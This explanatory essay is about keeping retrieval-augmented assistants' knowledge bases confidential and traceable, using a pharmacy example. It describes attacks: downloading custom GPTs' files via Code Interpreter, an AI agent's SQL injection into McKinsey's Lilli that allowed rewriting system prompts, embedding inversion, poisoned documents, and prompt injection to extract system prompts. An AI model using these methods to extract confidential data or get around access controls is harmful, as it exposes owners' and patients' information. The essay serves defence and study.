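Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one document can affect what an attacker sees. Let D be a knowledge base and D′ the same knowledge base with one document added or removed. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any set of possible answers A,

P(A | D) ≤ e^ε × P(A | D′)

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a document can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 10, the maximum factor is about 22,000, so adding a document could raise an answer's probability from one in a million to about 2%. The same bound limits how reliably a membership test can detect whether a document is in the knowledge base.

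To hide the contents from people who may ask questions, the software has to add randomness. *ScoreShield* (2026) describes one approach, in which an LLM proposes the next word separately from each of several documents and a randomised rule combines the proposals. A word that only one document supports is then unlikely to be chosen.

The budget for one answer doesn't cover a conversation. In the simplest accounting, the budgets add up:

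total ε ≈ number of questions × ε per question

A hundred questions at ε = 0.1 use a total ε of 10. To keep the same total for 2,000 questions, the pharmacy could use only ε = 0.005 for each, which would require much more randomness. Since an attacker can open several accounts, the pharmacy would have to count all its customers' questions together.

Zhang (2026) warns in *From One Query to Many* that published values of ε are hard to compare, partly because they may cover one answer or many and may protect different units. For example, if a guarantee of ε = 0.1 covers one document but a patient appears in 30, the bound for the patient is 30 times as large, or ε = 3.

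Researchers have found two ways to make the privacy budget last longer. *Private-RAG* (2025) presents what it calls the first differentially private RAG framework for multiple questions. ScoreShield describes a method that gives each document its own budget and stops using the document when that budget runs out. It cites a test with 100 questions and a total ε of 10. A busy public assistant might receive 100 questions in an hour, and the pharmacy's most useful leaflets would be the first it stopped using.

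The alternative is to use the whole privacy budget once, to create an artificial collection that imitates the original. The product can then answer any number of questions from it without further loss of privacy. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) compared this with a system that uses part of its budget on every question. As the number of questions grew, that system's accuracy fell considerably, while accuracy with the artificial collection stayed the same. However, the artificial collection served rare topics less well, which the researchers regard as an inherent drawback of protecting privacy.

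For many products, that drawback would defeat the purpose. Differential privacy suits questions whose answers depend on a pattern across many records, such as which side effects patients commonly report. It can't reliably convey a fact found in only one document, because the answers have to be nearly the same whether or not that document is included. If the pharmacy protected last month's recall notice this way with a small ε, the assistant couldn't reliably tell a customer that their tablets were in the recalled batch.

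## Leaks through files, databases and access rights

Someone who can open the pharmacy's files can read the staff guidance without asking the assistant. Even if the assistant refuses every suspicious question, the guidance can still leak if it is stored in a database without a password.

A RAG product keeps several copies of each document. For the guidance on codeine, these might include the original PDF, the 20 chunks cut from it, their embeddings, logged prompts, and backups of everything. The LLM controls none of these copies. Ordinary software security measures, such as login requirements and limits on what the server sends back, protect them.

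### Files attached to custom GPTs

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up by writing instructions and uploading up to 20 files for the model to consult. Many builders published theirs in OpenAI's GPT Store. For *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected the metadata (descriptive records) of 651,022 GPTs, of which 154,870 had knowledge files. They also talked to 1,466 GPTs and recorded 1,466 responses and 11,820 "flows", the structured messages that pass between OpenAI's server and the user's browser. Users can record flows without breaking into any system, because the server sends them to the user's own computer.

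The researchers found five routes by which files leaked.

| Route | What a user could get |
|---|---|
| Metadata in the store | The number and types of a GPT's files |
| First message of a conversation | Their titles and sizes |
| Retrieval messages | The text of 55.3% of the files in the GPTs tested |
| Code Interpreter | The original files |
| Asking the GPT | File names and some contents, partly invented |

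The first three routes all existed because the server sent the browser data that the page neither needed nor displayed. On the third route, a built-in search tool returned the text of whole files. It took the smallest files first and stopped at about 100,000 tokens, so some files did not leak. Shen and colleagues suggest that builders could upload 100,000 tokens of random text as a decoy, but they consider a redesign by OpenAI the proper solution.

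Code Interpreter lets a GPT write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's servers. The sandbox contained all of the GPT's knowledge files. OpenAI blocked ordinary users from downloading the originals, but not copies that the GPT made inside the sandbox.

The researchers tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files. They could download 1,177 original files from 284 of the 296 GPTs (95.95%) that had Code Interpreter on, and none from the 154 that had it off. The LLM's tendency to withhold files can hardly explain such a sharp difference, whereas Code Interpreter provided another way to access them.

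Of the 12 GPTs that resisted, six had a technical fault and six had instructions not to share their files. The search tool still gave access to the contents of the files in the six with instructions. The instructions didn't reliably prevent downloads either. The researchers combined each of three instructions with each of three ordinary system prompts and tried to download four test files from every combination. One instruction failed completely with all three system prompts, another failed with two, and the best let one file through with one system prompt.

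Most earlier studies had tested the fifth route, asking the GPT. They usually counted an attack as successful if the GPT named a file, although an LLM can make up file names. Shen and colleagues could check the names against the flows. The answers were 84% accurate with Code Interpreter on and 65% with it off, so an attacker who relied on answers alone would have collected some names of files that didn't exist.

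A separate study by Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025), *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, supports the finding about network traffic. The researchers captured conversations with 1,142 popular GPTs that had knowledge files. For 618 of them (54%), the traffic contained complete files, 3,645 in total, some of which held a bank's internal audit records. Some builders had told their GPT to refuse requests for files, but a refusal in the chat did not stop the server from sending the files to the browser.

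Many of the files didn't belong to the builders. Shen and colleagues examined 566 of the PDFs they had downloaded and classed 163 (28.8%) as infringing copyright, including books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly. These publishers also had an interest in keeping the files confidential, but they couldn't control whether a builder turned on Code Interpreter.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first known response was to warn builders that users could download files when Code Interpreter was on. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs could be leaking your sensitive data* (2023) reports that the warnings began within days of the outlet's first article on the problem. The company didn't say whether it considered the downloads a bug.

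*ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a related flaw. When one person used several GPTs, the GPTs' sandboxes weren't isolated from each other, so one GPT could read another's knowledge files. According to the post, OpenAI later turned Code Interpreter off by default for new GPTs.

OpenAI acknowledged Shen and colleagues' report, but their paper doesn't mention a fix. Even with the warning and the new default, builders had to avoid the problem themselves, and those who needed Code Interpreter for calculations had to accept the risk.

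Builders have also had trouble finding out what users can see. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, a builder describes tapping a citation in the iPhone app and getting the complete file, while the Mac version showed only its name. The builder was using the account that had created the GPT and didn't know whether customers could open the file too. A reply advised treating everything a custom GPT can access as public.

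OpenAI is now retiring the product. *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date, with an extension to February 2027 for some organisations, and directs builders to plugins. In OpenAI's documentation for plugins, a server supplies the data and checks who may have it, while the packaged part contains instructions, templates and other resources. This division is better, provided builders follow it. A builder who put a confidential price list among the packaged resources might have the same problem again.

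### The breach of McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant called Lilli for its own staff. McKinsey kept the contents of Lilli's knowledge base secret but publicly described how Lilli searched them. In early 2025 the firm's technology chief told The Stack, a technology news site, that Lilli used OpenAI's embedding models, combined semantic and keyword search, and reranked the results with a model from Cohere.

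In March 2026 the security startup CodeWall said it had hacked Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform, without logging in. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall says it gave an AI agent only a domain name. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests, and 22 of them required no login.

One of the open endpoints saved users' search queries in a database. The software handled the text of each query safely, but it copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command, so anyone who chose those names could alter the command. This is a form of SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software. The database's error messages helped the agent correct its attempts, and after 15 rounds it was receiving live data. The attack took two hours, and CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the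 AI usage cost $20.

CodeWall says the agent found 46.5 million chat messages, the names of 728,000 files and 3.68 million document chunks, which it calls the entire knowledge base. It also reports 95 configurations that revealed Lilli's system prompts and models.

An attacker would have struggled to get that much from Lilli's answers. At five chunks per question, retrieving all 3.68 million chunks would take at least 736,000 questions. That is more than staff ask Lilli in a typical month, if CodeWall's figure of just over 500,000 is right.

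The agent could also write to the database, which contained the system prompts. With one command, an intruder could have changed how Lilli answered everyone, without hiding an instruction in a document or extracting the prompt through conversation. Write access to the pharmacy's database would likewise let someone delete the rule that keeps the assistant from naming doses.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. With help from an outside forensics firm, McKinsey found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or clients' confidential information. The Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to McKinsey, who said the company stored the files themselves separately and that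 they were "never at risk".

The two accounts are compatible. A commentary on the case, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), distinguishes between data an intruder could have reached, data they opened and data they took. CodeWall's totals may count database rows that its agent could have read, and the company published no samples or screenshots that would show whether the agent opened them. McKinsey's statement covers only access to client data. It doesn't address whether outsiders could have read the firm's own research, which is what CodeWall says the chunks contained.

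McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability, but the totals are less certain because the company hasn't publicly endorsed them. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication, which would make a gross exaggeration less likely.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Most RAG databases store the text of each chunk beside its embedding, because the software needs the text for the prompt. An intruder who gets into such a database can simply read the text. But some operators keep the text on their own computers and send only the embeddings to an outside search service, hoping that anyone who steals the embeddings won't be able to work out the text from them.

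Embeddings don't give the protection that encryption does. Good encryption depends on a secret key, and without the key an attacker can't check whether a guess at the message is right. An embedding has no key, so anyone with the same embedding model can embed a guess and compare the two lists of numbers.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's addiction clinic sends every new patient the same letter, with only the name changed. A thief has the embedding of one patient's letter, a blank copy and a list of 5,000 local residents. The thief can insert each name, embed all 5,000 versions and look for the one whose similarity to the stolen embedding is 1. An ordinary computer can do this quickly, and the match would identify the patient.

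Attackers can also recover text without a template. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, embed that guess, and repeatedly correct it using the difference between the two embeddings. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly and could recover patients' full names from embedded clinical notes. Longer texts were harder to reconstruct, so the pharmacy's 500-token chunks probably could not be recovered word for word, but a thief might only want a name and a diagnosis.

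That method requires access to the embedding model that produced the stolen embeddings. Hiding which model was used may not protect the documents, because fingerprinting can often identify it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for the original model by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a familiar one. They did this without any examples of the same text in both, and could then infer sensitive information about the documents. An operator should therefore restrict access to embeddings as strictly as to the text.

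### Filtering before the search

The available protections work against different people.

| Protection | Customer asking questions | Intruder in the database | Hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by the user's rights | Yes | No | No |
| Separate index for each client | Only for other clients' documents | Only if each index has its own login | No |
| Leaving a document out | Yes | Yes, if no copy is there | Yes, if no copy is there |
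| Encrypting stored data | No | Only if the key is elsewhere | Only if the host lacks the key |
| Confidential computing | No | No, if the intruder uses a flaw in the product | Mostly |
| Logging | Helps detect misuse | Helps detect misuse | No |

Filtering by rights is the most useful protection against people who are allowed to ask questions. Before ranking anything, the software removes every chunk that the user may not read. If P is the whole collection, it searches only

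P(u) = { p ∈ P : user u may read p }

Suppose 200 of the pharmacy's 10,000 chunks are staff guidance. A customer asks about buying codeine, and the first, second and fourth best matches in the whole collection come from the guidance. With the filter, the software ranks only the other 9,800 chunks and adds the five best to the customer's prompt.

The answer depends on the system prompt, the conversation, the retrieved chunks, the LLM and chance. If the guidance has no influence on any of these, the answer can't reveal it, however cleverly the customer words the question. If D is the knowledge base with the guidance and D′ is the same one without it, then for any set of possible answers A,

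P(A | D) = P(A | D′)

This is differential privacy with ε = 0. The filter can achieve it for customers because they don't need the guidance. Pharmacists, who are allowed to read the guidance, still get exact answers from it.

The order of the steps matters. If the software picked the top five chunks first and then removed the forbidden ones, the customer's prompt would contain only two. The text of the guidance would still be protected, but the answer would be less complete. A customer who noticed that a question about codeine returned fewer sources than usual could also infer that a hidden document covered the subject.

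A filter can fail in several less obvious ways:

- A public leaflet may quote the guidance, or the pharmacy may have used the guidance to train the LLM.
- To save time, the software may reuse an answer that it wrote for a pharmacist when a customer asks the same question.
- Keyword search often gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. If the software counts words across all 10,000 chunks, the guidance can slightly affect a customer's ranking.
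- A chunk may lack the access rights of the document it came from, or keep old ones after the rights change.

The software also has to identify the user. It should do this from the login and never from the conversation, where a customer can claim to be a pharmacist. In agentic retrieval, the LLM may write the search query, but ordinary code should apply the access filter.

Products that search a company's existing file stores can use the access rights already set there. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes apps that connect ChatGPT to services such as SharePoint and Google Drive using OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to their account in another. If the app searches with an employee's own permissions, the company doesn't have to maintain a second list of who may read what.

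A filter works only on requests that pass through it. CodeWall's agent sent commands to Lilli's database without going through the assistant, so a filter in the assistant's search step wouldn't have stopped it.

### Separate indexes and documents left out

Suppose a software company runs assistants for 50 pharmacy chains. It could put all their documents in one index, the searchable store of chunks and embeddings, and label each chunk with its owner. If the developers then forgot to filter a search by owner, a customer of one chain could retrieve the internal documents of the other 49. The same mistake is much less harmful if each chain has its own index, because the search can reach only that chain's documents.

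Separate indexes don't control access within a chain, where customers and pharmacists may still share an index. They also do little against an intruder if one database account can open all 50, so each index needs its own login or key. The company would also have to store the same public leaflets 50 times, but text takes up very little space.

Leaving a document out of the index is more secure. Yan and colleagues advise GPT builders not to upload personal or financial data. Much of what companies put in a knowledge base probably doesn't need to be there. For example, an assistant for customers has no obvious use for the wholesaler's contract.

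Sometimes a product needs only one fact from a confidential document. The reply in *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* suggests keeping the data on a separate server and having the GPT request only the final result. If a customer asks a pharmacy's GPT what 30 tablets cost, the server could look up the wholesale price, add the margin and return "$6.40". The LLM never receives the wholesale price, so it can't disclose it. A rival could still collect thousands of retail prices, but the pharmacy publishes those anyway.

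### Encryption and the hosting company

Encrypting the disks protects the documents if someone steals a drive or a backup. It doesn't stop SQL injection, because the database decrypts the data for any command it accepts. Similarly, an encrypted connection hides an answer from the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, but the user's own browser has to decrypt the traffic, which is why Shen and colleagues could read it.

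The pharmacy could protect the text further by encrypting each chunk before storing it and keeping the key outside the database. An intruder with access only to the database would then be unable to read the chunks directly. However, ordinary similarity search needs unencrypted embeddings, so the intruder could still try to reconstruct the text from those. The pharmacy would also have to make sure none of its own endpoints decrypted chunks for people who hadn't logged in.

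The hosting company is harder to exclude, since it normally needs readable text to run the LLM. Recent evidence suggests this is a practical risk. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and login details as canaries. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties visited the addresses and used the login details. Inference marketplaces pass prompts on to whoever runs the model, and Dragos attributed the leaks partly to companies in these marketplaces reading prompts without permission and partly to intrusions at providers. Any retrieved chunks in those prompts would have been exposed in the same way.

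Confidential computing is meant to let a company use a host's machines without trusting the host's staff. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the host's administrators can't read. In a step called attestation, the hardware produces a signed record of the software running there, and the pharmacy checks that the software is the expected version before sending a key or a document.

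Confidential computing protects only the parts of the product that run in a protected area. If the pharmacy put its database in a protected area but used an ordinary hosted LLM, the LLM's host would still receive the retrieved chunks. The protection also depends on the chip maker's design, including how well it resists physical tampering. It does not protect against flaws in the pharmacy's own software, which would also run inside the protected area.

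### Logs

Logs rarely stop a leak, but operators can use them to detect one and work out its extent. Yan and colleagues recommend recording every access to knowledge files and looking for unusual patterns. Bulk copying should be easy to notice, since an ordinary question retrieves five of the pharmacy's chunks, while a thief with database access might read all 10,000 in a minute.

McKinsey found no evidence of access, but the reliability of that finding depends on the firm's records, which outsiders can't inspect. CodeWall claimed that a change to Lilli's prompts would have left no trace in any log. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* calls this too absolute, because any trace would depend on whether McKinsey recorded changes to its database and kept earlier versions of its prompts. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends doing both, so that a company can detect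 an unauthorised change and reverse it. The records should be kept in a separate system, because an intruder who can rewrite the prompts may otherwise be able to alter the records too.

Logs can also leak confidential information. Wharton describes three databases from Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair business, that a researcher found online without passwords. They contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. If the pharmacy logs complete prompts, its logs will gradually accumulate copies of the staff guidance that pharmacists have retrieved, and the filter on the knowledge base won't protect them. Recording each chunk's number instead of its text would still show who had read which chunk, but stolen logs would reveal much less.

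## What users lose when sources are hidden, and what the law requires

Suppose the pharmacy assistant starts telling customers that ibuprofen is safe to take with blood thinners, which is false and dangerous. The cause could be a planted leaflet, a mistake in a real one, or something the LLM learned in training, and each needs a different fix. An investigator who knows which chunks were in the prompt has to read five texts instead of 10,000.

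Provenance, the record of the documents behind an answer, is therefore a security property as well as a courtesy to readers. A system has it if an authorised person can take any past answer and find the text that shaped it, as that text stood at the time. An attacker might change a leaflet for a week and then change it back, so an investigator who had only logged chunk numbers would find harmless text. The pharmacy can avoid this by keeping old versions of its documents. Logging a hash, a short code calculated from the text, takes less storage, but it would show only that the leaflet had changed, not what it said when the answer was given.

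### Tracing a wrong answer to a planted document

A log can record exactly which chunks went into a prompt, but someone has to work out afterwards which of them the LLM relied on.

The simplest way to test whether a chunk caused an answer is to remove it and ask again. If the false advice appears in 18 of 20 runs with a certain leaflet in the prompt and in one of 20 without it, that leaflet very probably caused it. But the test fails if the attacker planted three leaflets that make the same claim. Removing any one of them leaves the other two, so the answer stays the same and none of the three appears to be responsible.

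*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes RAGForensics, a method that can handle several planted texts. It starts with a user's question and the wrong answer they received, retrieves the texts most likely to be responsible, and identifies the ones that led to that answer. It then repeats the search without them until the top-k contains no more poisoned texts. If someone had planted seven leaflets in the pharmacy's collection, the first round could find five and the second round the other two, whereas a log of the original answer would have identified at most five.

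RAGForensics searches for whole texts, but an attacker may have added one sentence to a genuine leaflet. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a tool, RAGCharacter, that tries to find the exact characters responsible. It aims to recover this chain:

(q, y) → c* → (ℓ*, r*)

Here q is the question, y the wrong answer and c* the responsible chunk, and ℓ* and r* mark where the harmful passage starts and ends. With that information, the pharmacy could delete the sentence and keep the leaflet. RAGCharacter works with LLMs that are available only through an interface, and the investigator doesn't need to know how the attacker planted the text. It does need a logged trace of the original answer, so it can't be used if the provider kept no log.

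Both tools need someone to notice a wrong answer first. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that looks for the attacker's intended answer inside the poisoned documents before anyone complains. The paper reports better detection than RAGForensics and a shorter average time per question. TRACE's developers ran both methods with the same LLMs but had to write their own version of RAGForensics, which may not match the original.

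Finding the text doesn't show who added it or whether they did so deliberately. For that, the pharmacy also needs a record of who added or changed each document and when.

### How often people check sources

Visible sources can prompt the complaints that start an investigation with RAGForensics, but only if customers read them. Mostly, they don't.

The largest gap between how often sources are shown and how often users read them appears in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of users, with results pages collected in April 2025. Users clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They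 ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The study was observational, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger an overview.

People check chatbots' sources somewhat more often. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

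Averages like these don't show the split between people who check and people who don't. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants received six questions, a chatbot, links supplied by the chatbot and links from elsewhere. The largest group, 82 people, consulted the outside links for all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants used the chatbot's own links less, and more people opened them for none of the questions than for any other number. Some participants were evidently willing to check but preferred evidence that the chatbot hadn't chosen.

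Even a 1% click rate can be enough to expose a bad document, because one person's complaint can protect everyone. Suppose that one customer in 100 opens the source and one in ten of those notices the problem and reports it. If 2,000 customers receive the false advice about ibuprofen, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^2000 ≈ 86%

If only 50 people receive the answer because it concerns a rare medicine, the chance is about 5%. Visible sources therefore give decent protection for popular questions but very little for obscure ones, where the pharmacy would have to rely on its own checks.

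### Does the source support the claim?

A citation helps only if the source supports the answer, and how often it does varies between products. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* found that Qwen's references were less accurate than other systems', yet satisfaction scores across the study were high, mostly above 4.0. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. An inaccurate citation may therefore be worse than none, because it reassures users who don't open it.

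A citation can also support an answer without being its source. Suppose the LLM takes its advice on codeine from the staff guidance, and the software then adds a link to a public leaflet that agrees. A customer who opened the leaflet would find the claim there, but an investigator tracing where the advice came from would be looking at the wrong document. The pharmacy's log should therefore record what was in the prompt as well as what the customer saw.

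### What citations give away

Providers have legitimate reasons to show less about their sources. The most obvious is that an attacker who plants a document can see from a citation that it worked. The attacker would usually learn this from the answer anyway, but citations also help explain why other attempts failed, which is more useful to the attacker.

In the earlier example of a planted leaflet that worked 42% of the time, an attacker using an answer-only interface would see 58 failures in 100 attempts and couldn't easily tell why. If the product lists everything it retrieved, the attacker can see that the retriever missed the document 30 times and the LLM ignored it 28 times, and work on each problem separately. RIPRAG succeeded without such a list, so hiding it slows attacks but doesn't prevent them.

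File names can be sensitive too, for example if the addiction clinic names referral letters after its patients. Links can be worse, because some file-sharing services create links that work for anyone who has them. The fingerprinting experiments showed that displayed passages also help outsiders identify the retriever.

Most of these leaks are fairly easy to fix. The pharmacy can show customers a plain description, such as "patient leaflet on ibuprofen, March 2026", instead of a file name. It can recheck a user's access rights when they click a link. If the software filters by access rights before the search, a customer's citations can't include the staff guidance.

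### Degrees of disclosure

Providers have options between showing everything and showing nothing. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) presented interviewees with three designs. In two, clicking a citation or a highlighted phrase opened a panel with excerpts from a web page and its address. The third put a small "Researched" label under the answer, and the label opened to show the number of sources and an overview.

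For the pharmacy, the main options are as follows.

| What the pharmacy does | Who gains | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the assistant uses retrieval | Customers, who learn that an answer may depend on documents | Existence, which a tester could detect anyway |
| Names the collection | Customers judging its quality, and the compendium's publisher | The source, including to rivals and poisoners |
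| Shows the passages | Customers who check, and anyone they warn | The contents and membership of those chunks, and clues to the retriever |
| Keeps a private log | The incident team, and later a court or regulator | Nothing to customers, but a thief could learn who asked what |
| Opens the system to an auditor | Patients, publishers and others who can't test it well from outside | Potentially everything, but only to the auditor |

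The pharmacy gives up very little by saying that its assistant uses retrieval, given how well ten questions can detect it. Jiang and colleagues argue that knowing this helps users choose which services to trust. That seems right, but the help is limited because a customer who knows only that the assistant consults "documents" can't tell whether they are a licensed compendium or a folder of customer reviews.

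Naming the collection is more informative. A customer can judge "the 2026 edition of a licensed drug compendium" without opening it, which matters because so few people open sources. But the name also tells the pharmacy's rivals who one of its suppliers is. It gives little help to anyone trying to poison the pharmacy's sources, because the public can't edit the compendium. Naming a public forum would help them more.

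Showing the retrieved passages helps users who check answers the most, but it also discloses the most. If a customer can see five chunks per question, they can extract text without persuading the LLM to reveal it, because the interface displays the exact wording. The pharmacy could reasonably show passages from its leaflets, since they are already public and showing them reveals little, and cite the compendium only by name.

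When an interface shows some sources and hides others, users can get a misleading picture of the evidence, much as readers did from OpenAI's incomplete list of search suppliers. For example, a pharmacist might see only a leaflet cited for an answer that also draws on a confidential contract. Adding "and one restricted document" would be more honest, but it would also reveal to the pharmacist that a restricted document on that subject exists.

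The pharmacy can combine the log and the audit with any of the other choices, including showing customers nothing. An auditor could also leak the collection, so the pharmacy would want a confidentiality agreement, and could let the auditor search the collection on the pharmacy's premises instead of taking a copy.

### Trade secrets

The law may support a provider that chooses secrecy. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

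The definition covers compilations, so a well-chosen collection might qualify even if some of its documents are public. The pharmacy's staff guidance could probably qualify too, if it gives the chain some advantage over rivals. The fact that a product uses retrieval is much less likely to qualify, because anyone can find it out with a few questions. The embedding model is harder to classify. TellTail needed 190 strange questions to identify one, and a court might or might not regard that as finding it out "readily".

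Because the law requires reasonable measures, poor security is a legal problem as well as a technical one. A company that kept documents in a database without a password would struggle to claim that it had protected them. An instruction in the system prompt might not be enough either, since relying on one goes against security guidance. Filters, logins and confidentiality agreements would all strengthen the pharmacy's case.

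Even a well-kept trade secret has no protection against someone who works it out fairly. Federal law counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage as improper means of acquiring a secret, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. *Reverse Engineering*, a passage from a legal treatise, notes that all state trade-secret laws also permit reverse engineering, and quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that it is "perfectly lawful to 'steal' a firm's trade secret by reverse engineering".

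A rival chain that asks the public assistant ordinary questions and studies the answers therefore looks fairly safe from a trade-secret claim, though it may still break the website's terms of use. A rival that logs in with a password stolen from a pharmacist does not look safe. The law is less clear about someone who uses a legitimate account but words the questions to trick the LLM into revealing its instructions. That could be reverse engineering or a kind of misrepresentation, and lawyers hoped a Massachusetts case would help decide which.

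### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence runs an AI product that answers medical questions for doctors. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials to get into the product and carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks to extract its secrets, mainly the system prompt.

Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway also included claims for computer fraud and breach of contract, but that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret and that the federal computer-fraud law didn't apply to a public website.

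The court never decided who was right. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. In October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence planned to pursue them in the Doximity case instead.

That case has ended too. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported a settlement on October 20. OpenEvidence had already settled its remaining suit of this kind, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The three lawsuits produced no final judgment on whether a company can keep trade-secret protection for text that its own chatbot will reveal to users.

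In *Will AI Upend IP?*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) note that the Pathway case left open whether information is "readily ascertainable" if a user can get it by prompting, and how much protection counts as reasonable when AI makes extraction easier. They also point out that courts usually give a visible interface far less protection than the hidden system behind it. That distinction is harder to apply to a RAG product, because text from the hidden collection can appear in the visible answer.

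The allegation about stolen credentials might have been easier to win, since theft and misrepresentation are improper whatever a court thinks of prompt injection. A provider that wants to rely on trade-secret law would be wise to require a login and an agreement for anything valuable. An attacker would then have to lie or break the agreement to get in, which would give the provider a more familiar claim to bring to court.

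### Which disclosure duties reach retrieval sources?

Most new AI transparency rules don't require a provider to tell users which documents its product retrieves. The rules that come closest are older or apply only in some cases.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach retrieval sources? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | A public summary of a general-purpose model's training data | Not unless the model learns from them |
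| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and marking its output | No |
| EU AI Act, supervision | Giving authorities access and explanations | Yes, but for the authorities, not users |
| EU data-protection law | Telling people where an organisation got their personal data | Yes, for that person's data only |
| US law on deception | Not misleading customers | Mainly if the provider makes claims about them |

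### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the mandatory parts of the training summary leave out data that a model receives through retrieval, such as the contents of a knowledge base, because the AI Act's text refers to training. The exception is a model that "actively learns" from this input. The duty to publish the summary falls on the provider of the general-purpose model, not on a business like the pharmacy that rents it.

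The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that the omitted retrieval data may significantly influence a model's output and may matter to people trying to exercise their rights, so providers may disclose it voluntarily. The result is rather odd for a copyright owner. The summary must list a website's domain name if the site supplied a large share of the scraped text used to train the LLM, but can omit it if the company's product only retrieves the site's pages, even for millions of answers.

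Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must ensure people know they are interacting with an AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content, and a grace period for older systems ended on December 2. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The pharmacy could meet these duties by clearly labeling its AI and properly marking the output, without mentioning its compendium.

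*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the stricter duties for high-risk AI systems, which include keeping automatic logs. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An assistant that answers questions about a shop's medicines may not count as high-risk, but it might if it qualifies as a medical device. Its provider would then have a legal reason to keep records that help explain a dangerous answer.

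The same regulation strengthens the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The office can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain it, and retain data and documents. It can also appoint independent outside auditors. It could use these powers to examine a hidden knowledge base. The powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. The pharmacy rents its LLM, so it would normally answer to a national authority instead.

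This kind of supervision doesn't directly help a customer who wonders where the advice on ibuprofen came from. The AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, and it must consider confidentiality when it publishes decisions.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to learn where an organisation got their personal data. Under Article 15, a person can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation got the data from someone else, it must also provide "any available information as to their source". Article 14 generally requires it to disclose the source even without a request, with exceptions such as when this would take disproportionate effort.

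A patient of the pharmacy chain's addiction clinic could use this right to learn that the clinic has a referral letter and which doctor sent it. That is a far better way to find out than asking the assistant 30 careful questions and calculating a score. Trade secrets may limit some of the details, but they can't justify withholding all information.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people whose personal data is in the collection ask where the organisation got it, but not which chunk influenced a particular answer. Someone who received bad advice drawn from a leaflet about ibuprofen can't use Article 15 to identify the leaflet, because the leaflet isn't personal data about them.

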